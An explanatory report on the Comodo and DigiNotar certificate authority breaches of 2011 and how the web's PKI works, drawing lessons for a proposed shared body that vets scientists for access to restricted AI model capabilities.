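# Certificate authority failures as a precedent for a shared body that vets scientists for hazardous AI access

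## What does a certificate authority do, and what would a shared vetting body do?

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. It checks that an applicant controls a particular web address, then issues a certificate, which is a digitally signed statement that ties the address to a cryptographic key. Browsers and operating systems accept the certificate because the companies that make them have put the CA on a list of trusted organisations. Online banking, shopping and webmail all depend on this system.

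Three CAs failed badly enough to change the rules for the others. In 2011 attackers obtained false certificates from Comodo and DigiNotar, a Dutch company. Between 2015 and 2018 the browser makers lost confidence in Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, and withdrew their trust in stages. These failures are relevant to AI companies, which restrict what their models will do in parts of biology and chemistry, where the same answer can help a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. Some companies let scientists they have vetted use the restricted abilities. If several companies used one shared organisation for this vetting, it would vouch for scientists much as a CA vouches for websites.

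### One visit to a website

When a visitor types a bank's address into a browser, the browser looks up where to connect and sends a first message. *The DNS-Based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE) Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol* (Hoffman and Schlyter, 2012) points out that the browser cannot tell at that moment whether the bank or an eavesdropper received the message. Encryption alone does not solve this problem, because a visitor can have an encrypted connection to a thief.

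The remedy starts with a pair of keys, two long numbers that the bank's computer generates together. The bank keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Other people can use the public key to encrypt messages that only the private key will decrypt. The bank can also use its private key to sign a document, and anyone holding the public key can check the signature. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, write the rule as

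verify(sign(m, sk), m, pk(sk)) = true

where m is the message, sk the secret (private) key and pk(sk) the public key that belongs to it. If someone alters a single letter of the message, or signs it with a different key, the check fails.

But a key pair doesn't identify its owner. An impostor can generate one in a second and label it with the bank's web address. A certificate prevents this by linking a public key to a name that the CA vouches for. In Treitz and Künnemann's simplified model, it has seven fields: the issuer, the subject (the bank's web address), the subject's public key, a type that marks whether the holder may sign further certificates, a serial number, a start date and an end date. The CA signs all seven together, so changing the key or the name invalidates the signature.

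The browser needs the CA's public key to check that signature, and a reason to trust that key. It gets both by following a chain of certificates. The bank's certificate is typically signed by an intermediate certificate, which the CA uses for everyday issuing, and the intermediate is signed by a root certificate. The root is self-signed, which proves nothing in itself. The browser trusts it only because it is in the root store, a list of accepted root certificates that the browser or operating system keeps on the visitor's device. CAs could sign websites' certificates directly with the root, but *TLS in the wild* (2015) describes the practice as "thoroughly discouraged". Using intermediates lets a CA keep the root's private key offline under lock.

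Before loading the page, the browser confirms that the chain ends at a root in its store, that the root's key verifies the signature on the intermediate, that the intermediate's key verifies the signature on the bank's certificate, and that today's date falls within the stated period. It also checks that the web address in the certificate matches the one the visitor typed. The bank's server must also prove that it holds the private key that goes with the certificate, because the certificate is public and anyone can copy it.

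The whole procedure depends on the root store, and a handful of companies decide what goes into one. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) lists Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as the keepers of the most popular ones. Google's Chrome long used the operating system's list but now has its own, and *Chrome Root Program Policy* (2026) reserves decisions about that list to Google's "sole discretion". CAs and browser makers write common rules through a voluntary organisation, the CA/Browser Forum, but those rules bind no CA until the browser makers adopt and enforce them (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). A CA that breaks the rules loses its business when browsers stop accepting its certificates, so the real enforcer is the relying party, meaning whoever acts on a credential.

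### Who checks the applicant

Before signing a certificate, a CA must check that the applicant controls the web address. This check is usually automatic. The CA may choose a random value and ask the applicant to place it on the website or in the address's public records, which only someone who controls the address could do. A basic certificate confirms this control and nothing else about the owner. Some certificates also name a company, and for those the CA reviews business documents too.

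CAs sometimes delegate this work to a registration authority (RA), a partner that identifies and checks applicants but does not sign certificates. The CA relies on the RA's checks, and the certificate a visitor's browser receives carries only the CA's signature. Under current rules, a CA may delegate much of the identity checking but must itself verify that an applicant controls the web address, a restriction the Forum adopted in 2017.

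A CA may let an organisation vouch for certificate requests from its own people. The rulebook calls the person who approves these requests an "Enterprise RA". The CA must still confirm that each requested address falls within the organisation's own verified domains, and it may not put another company's name on a certificate unless the two firms are affiliated or one acts as the other's agent.

### How a certificate ends

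Every certificate expires, so a wrong or stolen one eventually stops working by itself, and a shorter life limits the damage it can do. In 2018 the Forum introduced a limit of 825 days. Since March 2026 a website's certificate may last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The rules separately limit how long a CA may rely on an old check of the applicant. For a check that the applicant controls a web address, that limit is also 200 days now and will fall to ten days in 2029.

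Sometimes a CA has to revoke a certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), the technical standard for certificates on the internet, lists typical reasons such as a change of name, an employee's departure from an organisation and the suspected theft of a private key. The standard covers two ways for software to find out that a certificate has been revoked. The CA can publish a signed, dated list of revoked serial numbers, and software downloads the latest list before accepting a certificate. A CA may issue this list hourly, daily or weekly, so software can still accept a revoked certificate until the next list appears. Alternatively, the browser can check a certificate's status with the CA's server at the moment of use. This is faster,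 but the browser must then trust the server that answers.

In practice, neither mechanism worked well for ordinary browsing. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) found both mostly unused because of privacy and the burden of distributing the information. A live query reveals to the CA which site a person at a given internet address is opening. The Forum made live queries optional in March 2024. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, was answering about 340 billion of them a month in early 2025, but it shut the service down that August and now publishes only lists. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gave privacy as the main reason, because even a CA that deliberately keeps no records might retain them by accident, or a court might compel it to collect them. Browser makers also began shipping their own block lists, which let a browser reject a certificate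 without first fetching anything from the CA.

### Any authority could vouch for any site

The browser checks that a trusted CA signed the bank's certificate, but in the web's original design it did not check that the bank had chosen that CA. Any CA in the root store could therefore issue a valid certificate for any website without its owner knowing.

A failure at one CA can endanger websites and visitors that have never dealt with it. For example, a bank may buy its certificate from a careful CA, but an attacker breaks into a different CA, perhaps in another country, and has it sign a certificate that pairs the bank's address with the attacker's own public key. The attacker must also be able to intercept traffic between the visitor and the bank, as the operator of a public Wi-Fi network or a national telephone company can. When the visitor connects, the attacker presents the false certificate.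 The browser shows no warning because the chain ends at a trusted root, the signatures verify, the dates are in order and the name matches. The bank's genuine certificate is still valid, but it doesn't help because the visitor's browser never sees it.

This is roughly as if any country's passport office could issue valid passports for every other country. How far a border guard could trust a Swiss passport would then depend on the most careless passport office in the world.

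MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* put the number of companies trusted to issue certificates at about 650 in 2011. A later survey by Durumeric and colleagues, cited in *TrustBase* (2016), found more than 1,800 certificate authorities able to issue certificates for any website. The larger figure probably counts separate signing certificates rather than companies. In 2026, Treitz and Künnemann still describe hundreds of root CAs, each a single point of failure.

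All of this was technically avoidable. A 1993 design for secure email had a strict hierarchy in which a CA could certify only names beneath its own, so a company's CA could vouch only for that company's staff. Software could check this limit automatically. The later standard by Cooper and colleagues made such limits optional, leaving whoever certifies a CA to decide whether to write them into its certificate. The system for signing the internet's address records does restrict signers. Only "com", one level up, can sign the keys for example.com, so an untrustworthy signer can harm only the addresses below its own. In 2012, after several governments had tried to wiretap major websites through compromised CAs or their partners, Hoffman and Schlyter wanted to bring that restriction to websites and considered the CA model "fundamentally vulnerable" without it.

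Website owners expect CAs to issue certificates for their addresses only at the owners' request, as Google observed in 2017 when it proposed sanctions against Symantec. But the system's design did not guarantee this, and for most of the web's history owners had to rely on the good conduct of every CA. Later changes, including public logs that owners can search for false certificates, have improved their protection.

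### The same arrangement for scientists

Suppose a virologist studies how influenza proteins attach to human cells. A general-purpose AI model declines to answer some of her questions because the answers could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Several AI companies run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Without a shared check, she must pass each company's vetting separately.

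With a shared vetting body, a scientist would apply once. An office at her university would confirm her employment and role. The body would do the remaining checks, which might cover her identity, sanctions lists and her laboratory's safety oversight. It would then issue a researcher credential, a signed statement that a named scientist has passed defined checks. She would present this credential to each AI company. The company would verify the signature and dates, check that the credential had not been revoked, and have her prove with a private key that she is the person it describes. It would then lift some of the restrictions on her account.

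The roles line up as follows.

| Role | On the web | For restricted AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, which vouches for others | Certificate authority | Shared vetting body |
| Registration authority, which checks applicants for the issuer | Partner company, or an office inside the applicant's organisation | University office that confirms staff |
| Relying party, which acts on the credential | Browser | AI company |
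| Holder of the credential | Website | Scientist |
| Credential | Certificate tying a key to a web address | Researcher credential stating that a named person passed defined checks |
| List of accepted issuers | Root store | Each AI company's list of vetting bodies it accepts |
| Early cancellation | Revocation by list or live query | Revocation when, say, the scientist changes jobs or breaks the rules |
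| What acceptance brings | The page loads without a warning | The model answers with fewer restrictions |

The university office is most like the Enterprise RA, since it would vouch only for its own staff. It knows things an AI company would struggle to find out, such as whether a contract has ended or whether the laboratory described in an application exists.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) sets out a similar scheme, modelled on banks' identity checks. Researchers would apply through their home institution, which would confirm who they are and vouch for the proposed use. Each AI provider would keep its own list of trusted institutions, which would work like a root store. Universities are the issuers in that design. A shared vetting body would put one organisation between the universities and the AI companies, reducing the universities' role to that of a registration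 authority. For the riskiest models, Feldman and colleagues also consider a federal body that would vet individual researchers, which would be closer to a single issuer.

Shared vetting is attractive partly because it requires fewer checks. If 1,000 scientists each want access to the models of five companies, separate vetting takes 5,000 checks and shared vetting takes 1,000. This reduction would help companies that have no particular skill in judging a virologist's credentials, as well as scientists, who already seek approval for grants, protocols and laboratory work. Feldman and colleagues argue that one more request, made once through the institution, would add little to that load.

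The other reason for a shared body is a common standard. When every company sets its own standard, an applicant whom one company rejects can try the next, and one company may accept a legitimate researcher at a small institute while another refuses, for no reason anyone can explain. Feldman and colleagues note that banning a user for misuse is also much less effective if the user can move to a rival service, and they propose a registry of exclusions that all providers could consult. A shared vetting body could achieve much the same by revoking a single credential, provided the companies check for revocations.

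## How did the DigiNotar breach destroy trust in every certificate it had issued?

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its servers to sign at least 531 false certificates. Those servers held records of about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test certificates, so the known false ones made up less than half a percent of the total. Browser makers rejected the rest as well, because neither DigiNotar nor anyone else could establish which certificates were genuine.

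Most of the evidence comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011. The Dutch interior ministry soon took charge of the investigation. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs the break-in from about 400 disk copies of 265 systems.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder enters web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network |
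| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The CA servers sign the first false certificates |
| 19 July | DigiNotar detects false certificates and starts revoking them |
| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Google traffic in Iran begins |
| 28 August | A user in Iran makes a false Google certificate public |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes that certificate |
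| 3 September | A director acting for the Dutch state takes over operations |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

### From the web servers to the signing keys

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration among notaries. By 2011 it sold website certificates, certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and certificates for PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's certificate system. Vasco, an American security company, bought it early that year.

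DigiNotar had elaborate physical security. Staff had to pass through several card-operated doors, then use a hand scan and a PIN code to enter the inner room that held the CA servers. The CAs' private keys were kept in a hardware security module, which signs with a key without releasing it in readable form, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. Two people had to approve a customer's request before an employee passed it on for signing.

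The network was much less secure. DigiNotar had divided it into 24 segments, and nobody could reach the CA servers directly from the internet. But the firewall between the segments allowed many exceptions, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that DigiNotar had neither strictly defined nor enforced its security zones. The intruder broke in through public web servers running outdated software with known flaws, moved into the office network, and reached the CA servers from there two weeks after first breaking in.

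Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011), found that all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, a group of machines under common administration. One administrator's username and password therefore gave access to all of them, and the password was weak. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, and there were strong signs that the CA servers, though kept in a shielded room, could be reached from the staff's management network. The final report concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers.

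The intruder could create false certificates without stealing a private key. Once a key was active, the CA software used the module to sign any request that reached the software. Approval by two people took place earlier, in a separate administrative system that the intruder bypassed. Some keys were always active so that the software could automatically sign new lists of revoked certificates. This also left them available for signing false certificates.

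The first attempts to create false certificates, on 2 July, failed. On 10 July two of the servers signed 283, and 124 more followed on each of 18 and 20 July. Of the 531 certificates, 344 named websites, including those of Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA, the Israeli and British foreign intelligence services, and the Tor Project, whose software helps people avoid surveillance. The other 187 imitated the names of CA roots, such as "VeriSign Root CA", but none of the false certificates Fox-IT recovered could be used to sign others.

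A script on one server contained a boastful message with the same signature that an intruder had left at Comodo in March. Several traces led to internet addresses in Iran. De Tomas Colatin writes in *DigiNotar (2011)* that the hacker claimed to be punishing the Dutch government for failing to prevent the Srebrenica massacre of 1995. Fox-IT's explanation, that the aim was to spy on people in Iran, fits better with the choice of websites and what happened next.

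### Detection and silence

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it found certificates that no customer had ordered, the first issued nine days earlier.

By Prins's count, the company revoked 128 certificates that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. The total of 332 matches the number of false certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from the databases, so DigiNotar had apparently revoked every false certificate it could find in its own records. It had also brought in an outside security firm, and on 28 July it learned that someone at an Iranian internet address had checked the status of a false certificate. By the end of the month, the staff believed they had contained the incident.

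DigiNotar did not tell the browser makers. In Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), the head of Firefox engineering complained that DigiNotar had known for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site. The company also did not tell the Dutch government, although its contract required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran PKIoverheid. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service, calls this concealment and attributes the late discovery that certificates were unreliable to it.

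Early accounts disagree about the dates. SiliconANGLE (2011) gave 17 June as the date of entry and then said DigiNotar noticed the break-in "on the 19th", which reads as if the company took two days to notice rather than 32. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, dated the hack itself to 19 July, the day it was detected. Prins's interim report contains a more consequential error in one list, which says DigiNotar discovered and revoked the false Google certificate on 29 July, before the mass interception began. Elsewhere the report gives the date as 29 August, which the server logs confirm.

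### Interception in Iran

On 10 July, DigiNotar's server signed the certificate that caused the damage, which covered every address ending in google.com. It was tried a few times at the end of the month, and its use rose sharply on 4 August.

To exploit the certificate, the attackers had to divert people trying to reach Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think they most likely planted false entries in the servers that translate web addresses into network locations. Such entries expire after a while, which would explain why the traffic rose in peaks and then suddenly fell. Diverted users arrived at an imitation Google site, and their browsers accepted the certificate.

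DigiNotar's own equipment recorded the attack. Many browsers checked with its status server whether the certificate was still valid, and between 30 July and 29 August the server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 different internet addresses. The server had no record of the certificate, but under the technical standard it returned "good" for any serial number that the company had not revoked.

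The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of people, because a household or office may share one address and one person may use several in a month. Some older software, such as Internet Explorer 6, never sent status queries, so its users do not appear in the figures.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues write in their summary that 95% of the victims' addresses were Iranian, but that figure is the share of queries that came from Iran (634,665 of 665,974). Only about 6,000 of the addresses, or 2%, were outside Iran. A sample of these consisted mainly of relays that hide a user's location, so many of the people using them were probably in Iran too.

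Anyone intercepting such a connection could read a user's email and capture the password. They could also copy the login cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in, and use it to open the mailbox later. From the mailbox they could reset the user's Facebook or Twitter password. Revoking the certificate would not undo any of this, and Prins advised all users in Iran to log out and preferably change their passwords. It is not known how much mail the attackers read.

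### The warning in Chrome

The ordinary checks could not expose the certificate, because a trusted CA really had signed it. Google's browser, Chrome, made one more check. ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, had announced it on 4 May, six weeks before the break-in. For most Google sites, Chrome refused the connection unless the chain of certificates included a public key from a short list built into the browser. The list included keys belonging to Google and to the CAs it used, such as VeriSign and GeoTrust, but none belonging to DigiNotar.

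On 28 August a customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted the resulting warning and details of the certificate on a Google support forum. (The Dutch inspectorate that later reviewed the crisis dates the post to 27 August.) In *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, Palmer (2011) credited this check, called pinning, with having "uncovered this whole mess". He also pointed out that Chrome did not let users ignore the warning and continue. The attackers could still keep Chrome users from reaching Gmail, but they could not impersonate it.

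This protection covered only sites whose keys Google had built into Chrome, so it could not have revealed a false certificate for Yahoo, for instance. Langley (2011) wrote in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail* that he believed no other browser had this protection. He called the built-in list a "crappy, dangerous solution" that was feasible only because Google could update Chrome very quickly. InfoQ (2023) reported that Chrome for Android gained the check only with version 106. A later scheme let any website declare its own keys, but a mistake could make a site unreachable. According to OWASP's *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, the few browsers that supported this scheme had dropped it by 2019 because of outages and complexity.

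Germany's federal computer emergency team saw the forum post and told its Dutch counterpart, Govcert, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate at 19:09 that evening.

In July, DigiNotar did not know about the false Google certificate used in the mass interception, so a list of the false certificates it had found would not have blocked that one. But its databases contained at least one other false certificate for Google, and the interception began 16 days after the first discovery. An earlier warning could have led Google to look for more and browser makers to consider dropping DigiNotar before most of the victims were exposed. DigiNotar also had evidence in its own logs. From 4 August, its status server received an average of about 25,000 queries a day about a serial number missing from the company's records. Fox-IT recommended that CAs check their query logs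 for such requests.

### Why revoking the known certificates was not enough

DigiNotar's logs recorded the name on each new certificate but not the serial number needed to revoke it. The serial numbers were in the databases, where the intruder had deleted or altered some records. For 198 of the 531 false certificates, Fox-IT found only a log entry, so DigiNotar could not put them on a revocation list. Even the Google certificate, whose serial number was public by then, was missing from the management software, so staff had to make a second certificate with the same number and revoke that one.

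The total of 531 was a minimum. Fox-IT recognised the false certificates by their conspicuous names, and one made out to an obscure company would have looked legitimate. The logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and they had gaps, including about eight hours on 2 July on the server that issued government certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues describe how an intruder could have copied the databases and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the copies, which would have removed every trace. So although a suspicious entry was some evidence of misuse, a log without one could not rule out further false certificates. De Tomas Colatin writes that the intruder was able to delete all the log files, but many survived, though nobody could rely on them.

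Fox-IT then compared the serial numbers stored by the software with the certificates it could find. On four of the eight servers, 236 numbers matched no certificate. Software errors or abandoned requests might explain some of them, but one belonged to the Google certificate. Two were on the server for government certificates. As a precaution, DigiNotar revoked the certificates for all the unexplained numbers, but this did not help with any certificates whose numbers the intruder had erased.

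Smartcard records might have cleared some of the CAs. A server could sign with a key only after a smartcard had activated it, so the intruder could not have used a key whose card was locked away throughout the break-in. DigiNotar could give this assurance for only one group of keys, used for card payments in shops, whose smartcard had reportedly been in a vault the whole time. It had no records for the others.

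Genuine certificates could not be reliably separated from forged ones, because the CA software may have been able to produce a certificate with the same name, serial number and dates as an existing one, differing only in the public key and an identifier derived from it. Suppose a Dutch city had a genuine certificate from 2010 and the intruder forged a matching one in July 2011. Revoking the forgery by its serial number would also revoke the city's certificate. Rejecting only certificates dated after the break-in would miss the forgery, since it would carry the 2010 date.

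On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its status server to report any serial number missing from the company's records as revoked. Browsers that checked the server then rejected the unknown certificates, but a fraudulent certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one would still have passed, and some software never checked. The internet standard for certificates requires a compromised CA to revoke every certificate it has issued. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that all of DigiNotar's certificates had to be revoked except those for card payments. An organisation that vouched for scientists would be in the same position if it could not work out which credentials it had signed.

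### The Dutch government's certificates

The Dutch state depended on DigiNotar for much more than websites. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* lists tax assessments, employee insurance and DigiD, the national login for dealings with government. It also lists notaries and bailiffs, who used certificates for entries in the land register. Many of these certificates secured automatic exchanges between computers, where no person would see a warning and decide what to do.

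On 30 August DigiNotar told Govcert that the break-in affected only certificates sold under its own brand. The government asked Mozilla to exempt the state's PKIoverheid certificates from its ban, and Mozilla agreed. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates. That night the interior minister announced that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar and could not guarantee the reliability of government websites. Mozilla withdrew the exemption. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) reported that officials advised citizens not to log in to sites that used the certificates until the site owners had replaced them.

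By then the state was also taking over DigiNotar's operations, with the agreement of Vasco's board. According to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's review, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, officials did so partly because they wanted an orderly move to other CAs and feared that browser makers would otherwise reject every PKIoverheid certificate, including those from issuers that had done nothing wrong.

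The more immediate problem was that Microsoft was about to release an update that would make Windows reject all DigiNotar certificates. Officials thought this might interrupt essential traffic, possibly including payments. If they called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, the public would lose confidence in the government. Calling them unsafe might cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Microsoft agreed to delay the update in the Netherlands by a week, according to Dirkx. During that week, many Dutch computers still accepted certificates that the government had publicly said it no longer trusted.

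The government had prepared poorly. Dirkx found that it did not know how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held, or what they were for. The ministry had assumed that DigiNotar kept its government work separate from the rest, and relied on an accredited auditor to confirm that there were no problems. Auditors examined a CA in full only once every three years, with partial checks in between, and never came unannounced. Their last report on DigiNotar dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. The telecoms regulator, which supervised certificates for legal signatures, had not yet asked for it. More broadly, the Dutch Safety Board found in June 2012 that the heads of public bodies were much too remote from digital security, according to a summary in the Dutch trade publication Computable.

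Fox-IT could not examine two machines because the tax and customs administration needed them to keep running. DigiNotar revoked its government certificates on 28 September and most of its remaining public ones on 1 November, but the tax administration kept its own certificates, took extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk. Dirkx concluded that public services had escaped serious disruption, partly by luck. The bad news had come on a Friday, which gave officials a weekend to act.

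### Removal and bankruptcy

Browser makers could stop accepting DigiNotar's certificates, but they could not replace them. In its first security notice, Mozilla (2011) removed the company's root from its products and told customers to find another supplier. Removing the root was not enough if another CA had also signed one of DigiNotar's certificates, because a browser could then build a chain to that CA's root and accept it. In a second notice on 6 September, Mozilla (2011) therefore explicitly blocked DigiNotar's root and several of its intermediates.

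Mozilla said it made the removal permanent because DigiNotar had failed to report the breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. The decision also affected customers who had done nothing wrong, and a reader commenting on Mozilla's announcement objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that no CA had a right to a place in its products, and that keeping DigiNotar would endanger many more people than removing it would harm.

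The telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration for legal signatures on 14 September. The company filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court declared it bankrupt the next day, a little over three weeks after the forum post. Computable reported that Vasco ordered its own inquiry, partly to decide whether to seek compensation from DigiNotar's former main shareholders. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, subtitled its paper on the affair "Certificate authorities lose authority".

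Breaches did not usually bankrupt a certificate authority. Access Now's *Weakest Link in the Chain* contrasted DigiNotar with Comodo, which issued false certificates the same year and, in the digital rights group's view, suffered no consequences. Mozilla defended the difference in treatment by saying that Comodo had detected, contained and immediately reported its false certificates.

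## How did one Comodo partner's account produce false certificates?

On the evening of 15 March 2011, someone logged in to Comodo's ordering system with the username and password of an Italian partner and ordered nine certificates. The partner was a registration authority (RA), so Comodo relied on it to check applicants. Comodo's servers signed all nine certificates.

According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the attacker took over one user account at this RA and created a new login under it. Comodo's own systems and private keys remained intact. Eight of the nine certificates named real web addresses: mail.google.com, www.google.com, login.live.com, login.skype.com, addons.mozilla.org and login.yahoo.com (three certificates). The ninth named "global trustee", which is not a web address, though Comodo counted it as one of seven domains.

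An internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately. According to *The Recent RA Compromise* (Hallam-Baker, 2011), Comodo's blog post about the attack, the attacker was still using the account when the company suspended it. Comodo revoked all nine certificates but could not tell how many the attacker had received. It was sure of only one, a certificate for login.yahoo.com that appeared on a server in Iran. When someone first tested that certificate, Comodo's status server returned "revoked", and the Iranian server soon went offline.

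### The checks this partner could skip

Netcraft's *Two further Comodo RA accounts compromised* reported the hacker's claim that he had entered InstantSSL.it, the partner's website, by inserting database commands into its input. Computerwoche's *Solo Iranian hacker takes credit for Comodo certificate attack* added that he had found a program file on the server and extracted the Comodo username and password from it. Comodo's technical chief, Robin Alden, called the hacker's account broadly accurate in a reply that Markham (2011) forwarded to Mozilla's policy mailing list in *Responses from Comodo*. The partner had written the program file, and Comodo had not known it existed.

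The password was enough because Comodo let this partner decide whether an applicant controlled a web address. Schultze (2011) opened a discussion on the same list in *Web Browsers and Comodo Announce A Successful Certificate Authority Attack*, and Alden explained there that just under 9% of Comodo's RAs could make this decision themselves. For the others, Comodo sent an email to an address at the domain, or to one in the domain's public registration record, and waited for confirmation. Such an email would have gone to Google or Yahoo, which had not ordered the certificates.

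This partner had few customers, knew them well and spoke their language. Comodo had reviewed its checks and found them good. Alden admitted that the company had guarded against a partner neglecting its duties but had not adequately considered that an attacker might take one over completely. Comodo also had a check that flagged orders for famous names, but had switched it off for a few RA accounts.

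Smith (2011), a reply with the same title, listed other easy precautions. Comodo could have connected to each site and seen that it already had a certificate from a different CA. Its software could also have rejected "global trustee" because it could not be a real address.

Comodo had been warned by an earlier failure at a reseller called CertStar. After that failure, one commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker called it "a pretty unpleasant surprise" that auditors might allow a CA to outsource its checks to resellers. Comodo then told Mozilla that it had added its own domain check for "the vast majority" of partner orders. In 2011 several people on the mailing list called this a lie. Gervase Markham of Mozilla replied that 91% could fairly be called "the vast majority". He was right, but an attacker needed only one partner from the remaining 9%, because each partner could order certificates for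 any site in the world.

Comodo's software let an Enterprise RA approve certificate requests only for its own organisation, so a stolen Enterprise RA account could not have produced a certificate for Google. A university office that confirmed scientists for a shared vetting body would pose a similarly limited risk if the body's software let it confirm only the university's own scientists.

### Why browsers had to block the certificates themselves

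Comodo revoked the certificates, but many browsers accepted a certificate if their revocation query went unanswered, a behaviour known as soft-fail. An attacker who controlled a user's connection could send the user to an imitation of Yahoo and block the browser's query to Comodo. So Google, Mozilla and Microsoft shipped updates that blocked the certificates by serial number.

ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) describes how Adam Langley of Google tested this on 18 March. He wrote a small program that relayed encrypted connections between the browser and the internet but answered every revocation query with an error. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari showed no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 on Windows only removed the special mark it showed for sites with a verified company name. Chrome on Windows and Mac displayed a small warning that Langley expected many people to ignore.

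An attacker close to Yahoo's servers could intercept every visitor's traffic to Yahoo but probably not their browsers' queries to Comodo, so the browsers would still receive notice that the certificate was revoked. An attacker who runs a café's Wi-Fi can reach far fewer people but controls everything they send, including those queries.

Browser makers had reasons for their leniency. Langley pointed out that if a large CA's status service failed for six hours, strict browsers would reject a large part of the secure web. ImperialViolet (2012) gave the more everyday example of networks that block all other sites, including the CA's, until the user signs in on an encrypted page. In the Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011), Jacob Appelbaum wanted browsers to refuse the connection anyway and to drop any CA that could not keep its service running.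 Langley preferred certificates that lasted only a few days, which would make revocation unnecessary.

Microsoft acknowledged in *Fraudulent Digital Certificates Could Allow Spoofing* (2011) that Internet Explorer might trust a revoked certificate when the revocation check failed. It blocked the certificates on Windows computers on 23 March, but did not begin updating Windows Phone 7 devices until 3 May, and its Zune HD media player did not get the update until July. In *SSL CA compromise in the wild*, Gutmann (2011) concluded that no browser maker trusted the standard revocation methods to deal with these certificates.

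Soft-fail also weakens the evidence that nobody used the certificates. Comodo's status server received only two queries about them, apart from tests by Comodo and the companies it had notified. One query came from the attacker's address and the other from close by. But an attack that blocked the queries would have left no trace in the server's logs. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) acknowledged this possibility, though neither Mozilla nor Comodo found any sign of it.

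### Eight days before the full announcement

Comodo told Microsoft and Mozilla on 16 March but published its own account only on the 23rd. Appelbaum worked out much of the story sooner. On the evening of the 16th he noticed a new list of forbidden serial numbers in Chrome's public source code. He downloaded the revocation lists of nearly every CA, searched them for those numbers, and found matches on a Comodo root's lists. He then agreed with Mozilla to keep quiet until 22 March, when it planned to release Firefox 4. Microsoft's update was not ready by then, and the companies discussed delaying another day, but Mozilla published some details on the 22nd.

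Mozilla had feared that attackers who knew of its plans would block the Firefox update. It also worried that the obvious advice to users, such as setting Firefox to require an answer to every revocation query, would stop many legitimate sites from working. On 25 March it called its silence "the wrong decision". The criticism seems fair, because Mozilla believed the attacker already knew that Comodo had revoked the certificates, so the secrecy mainly kept users from protecting themselves. Appelbaum also objected that Comodo had told only the "principal browsers" and the owners of the affected domains, and not the Tor Project, which ships its own browser.

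### Were there two more compromised partners?

On 29 March Alden wrote on the mailing list that "two further RA accounts have since been compromised" and that Comodo had withdrawn their privileges. Together with the first account, that makes three, which fits the hacker's claim to have taken over three Comodo resellers.

Two days later, Comodo published a different version, saying that it had "detected and thwarted" an intrusion into one reseller's account on 26 March and that a second suspected intrusion had turned out to be the reseller's own login error. These are probably the two cases Alden had counted, with one reclassified after investigation. But Comodo published no evidence for the change and had an obvious interest in the milder version. Alden later said the hacker's claims were broadly accurate, but this does not settle how many resellers were breached, because Mozilla had asked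 him about earlier messages, not the one that mentioned three resellers. Alden and Comodo agree that no further false certificates resulted.

### New controls on partners

Comodo took away every partner's right to check applicants and did the work itself. In *Comodo Action Items*, Kathleen Wilson set out what Mozilla expected before any partner regained that right. Comodo had to check that the applicant for each certificate controlled the web address, flag every order for a high-value name, and accept partner logins only from approved internet addresses. Partners' staff would need a smartcard or USB token as well as a password.

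Comodo also had to stop signing customers' certificates directly with its root, which is how it had signed all nine false ones. Mozilla wanted Comodo to use a separate intermediate certificate for each partner or group of related partners, and to keep control of the keys itself. Browser makers could then reject every certificate ordered through one bad partner without affecting Comodo's other customers, which they had been unable to do in March.

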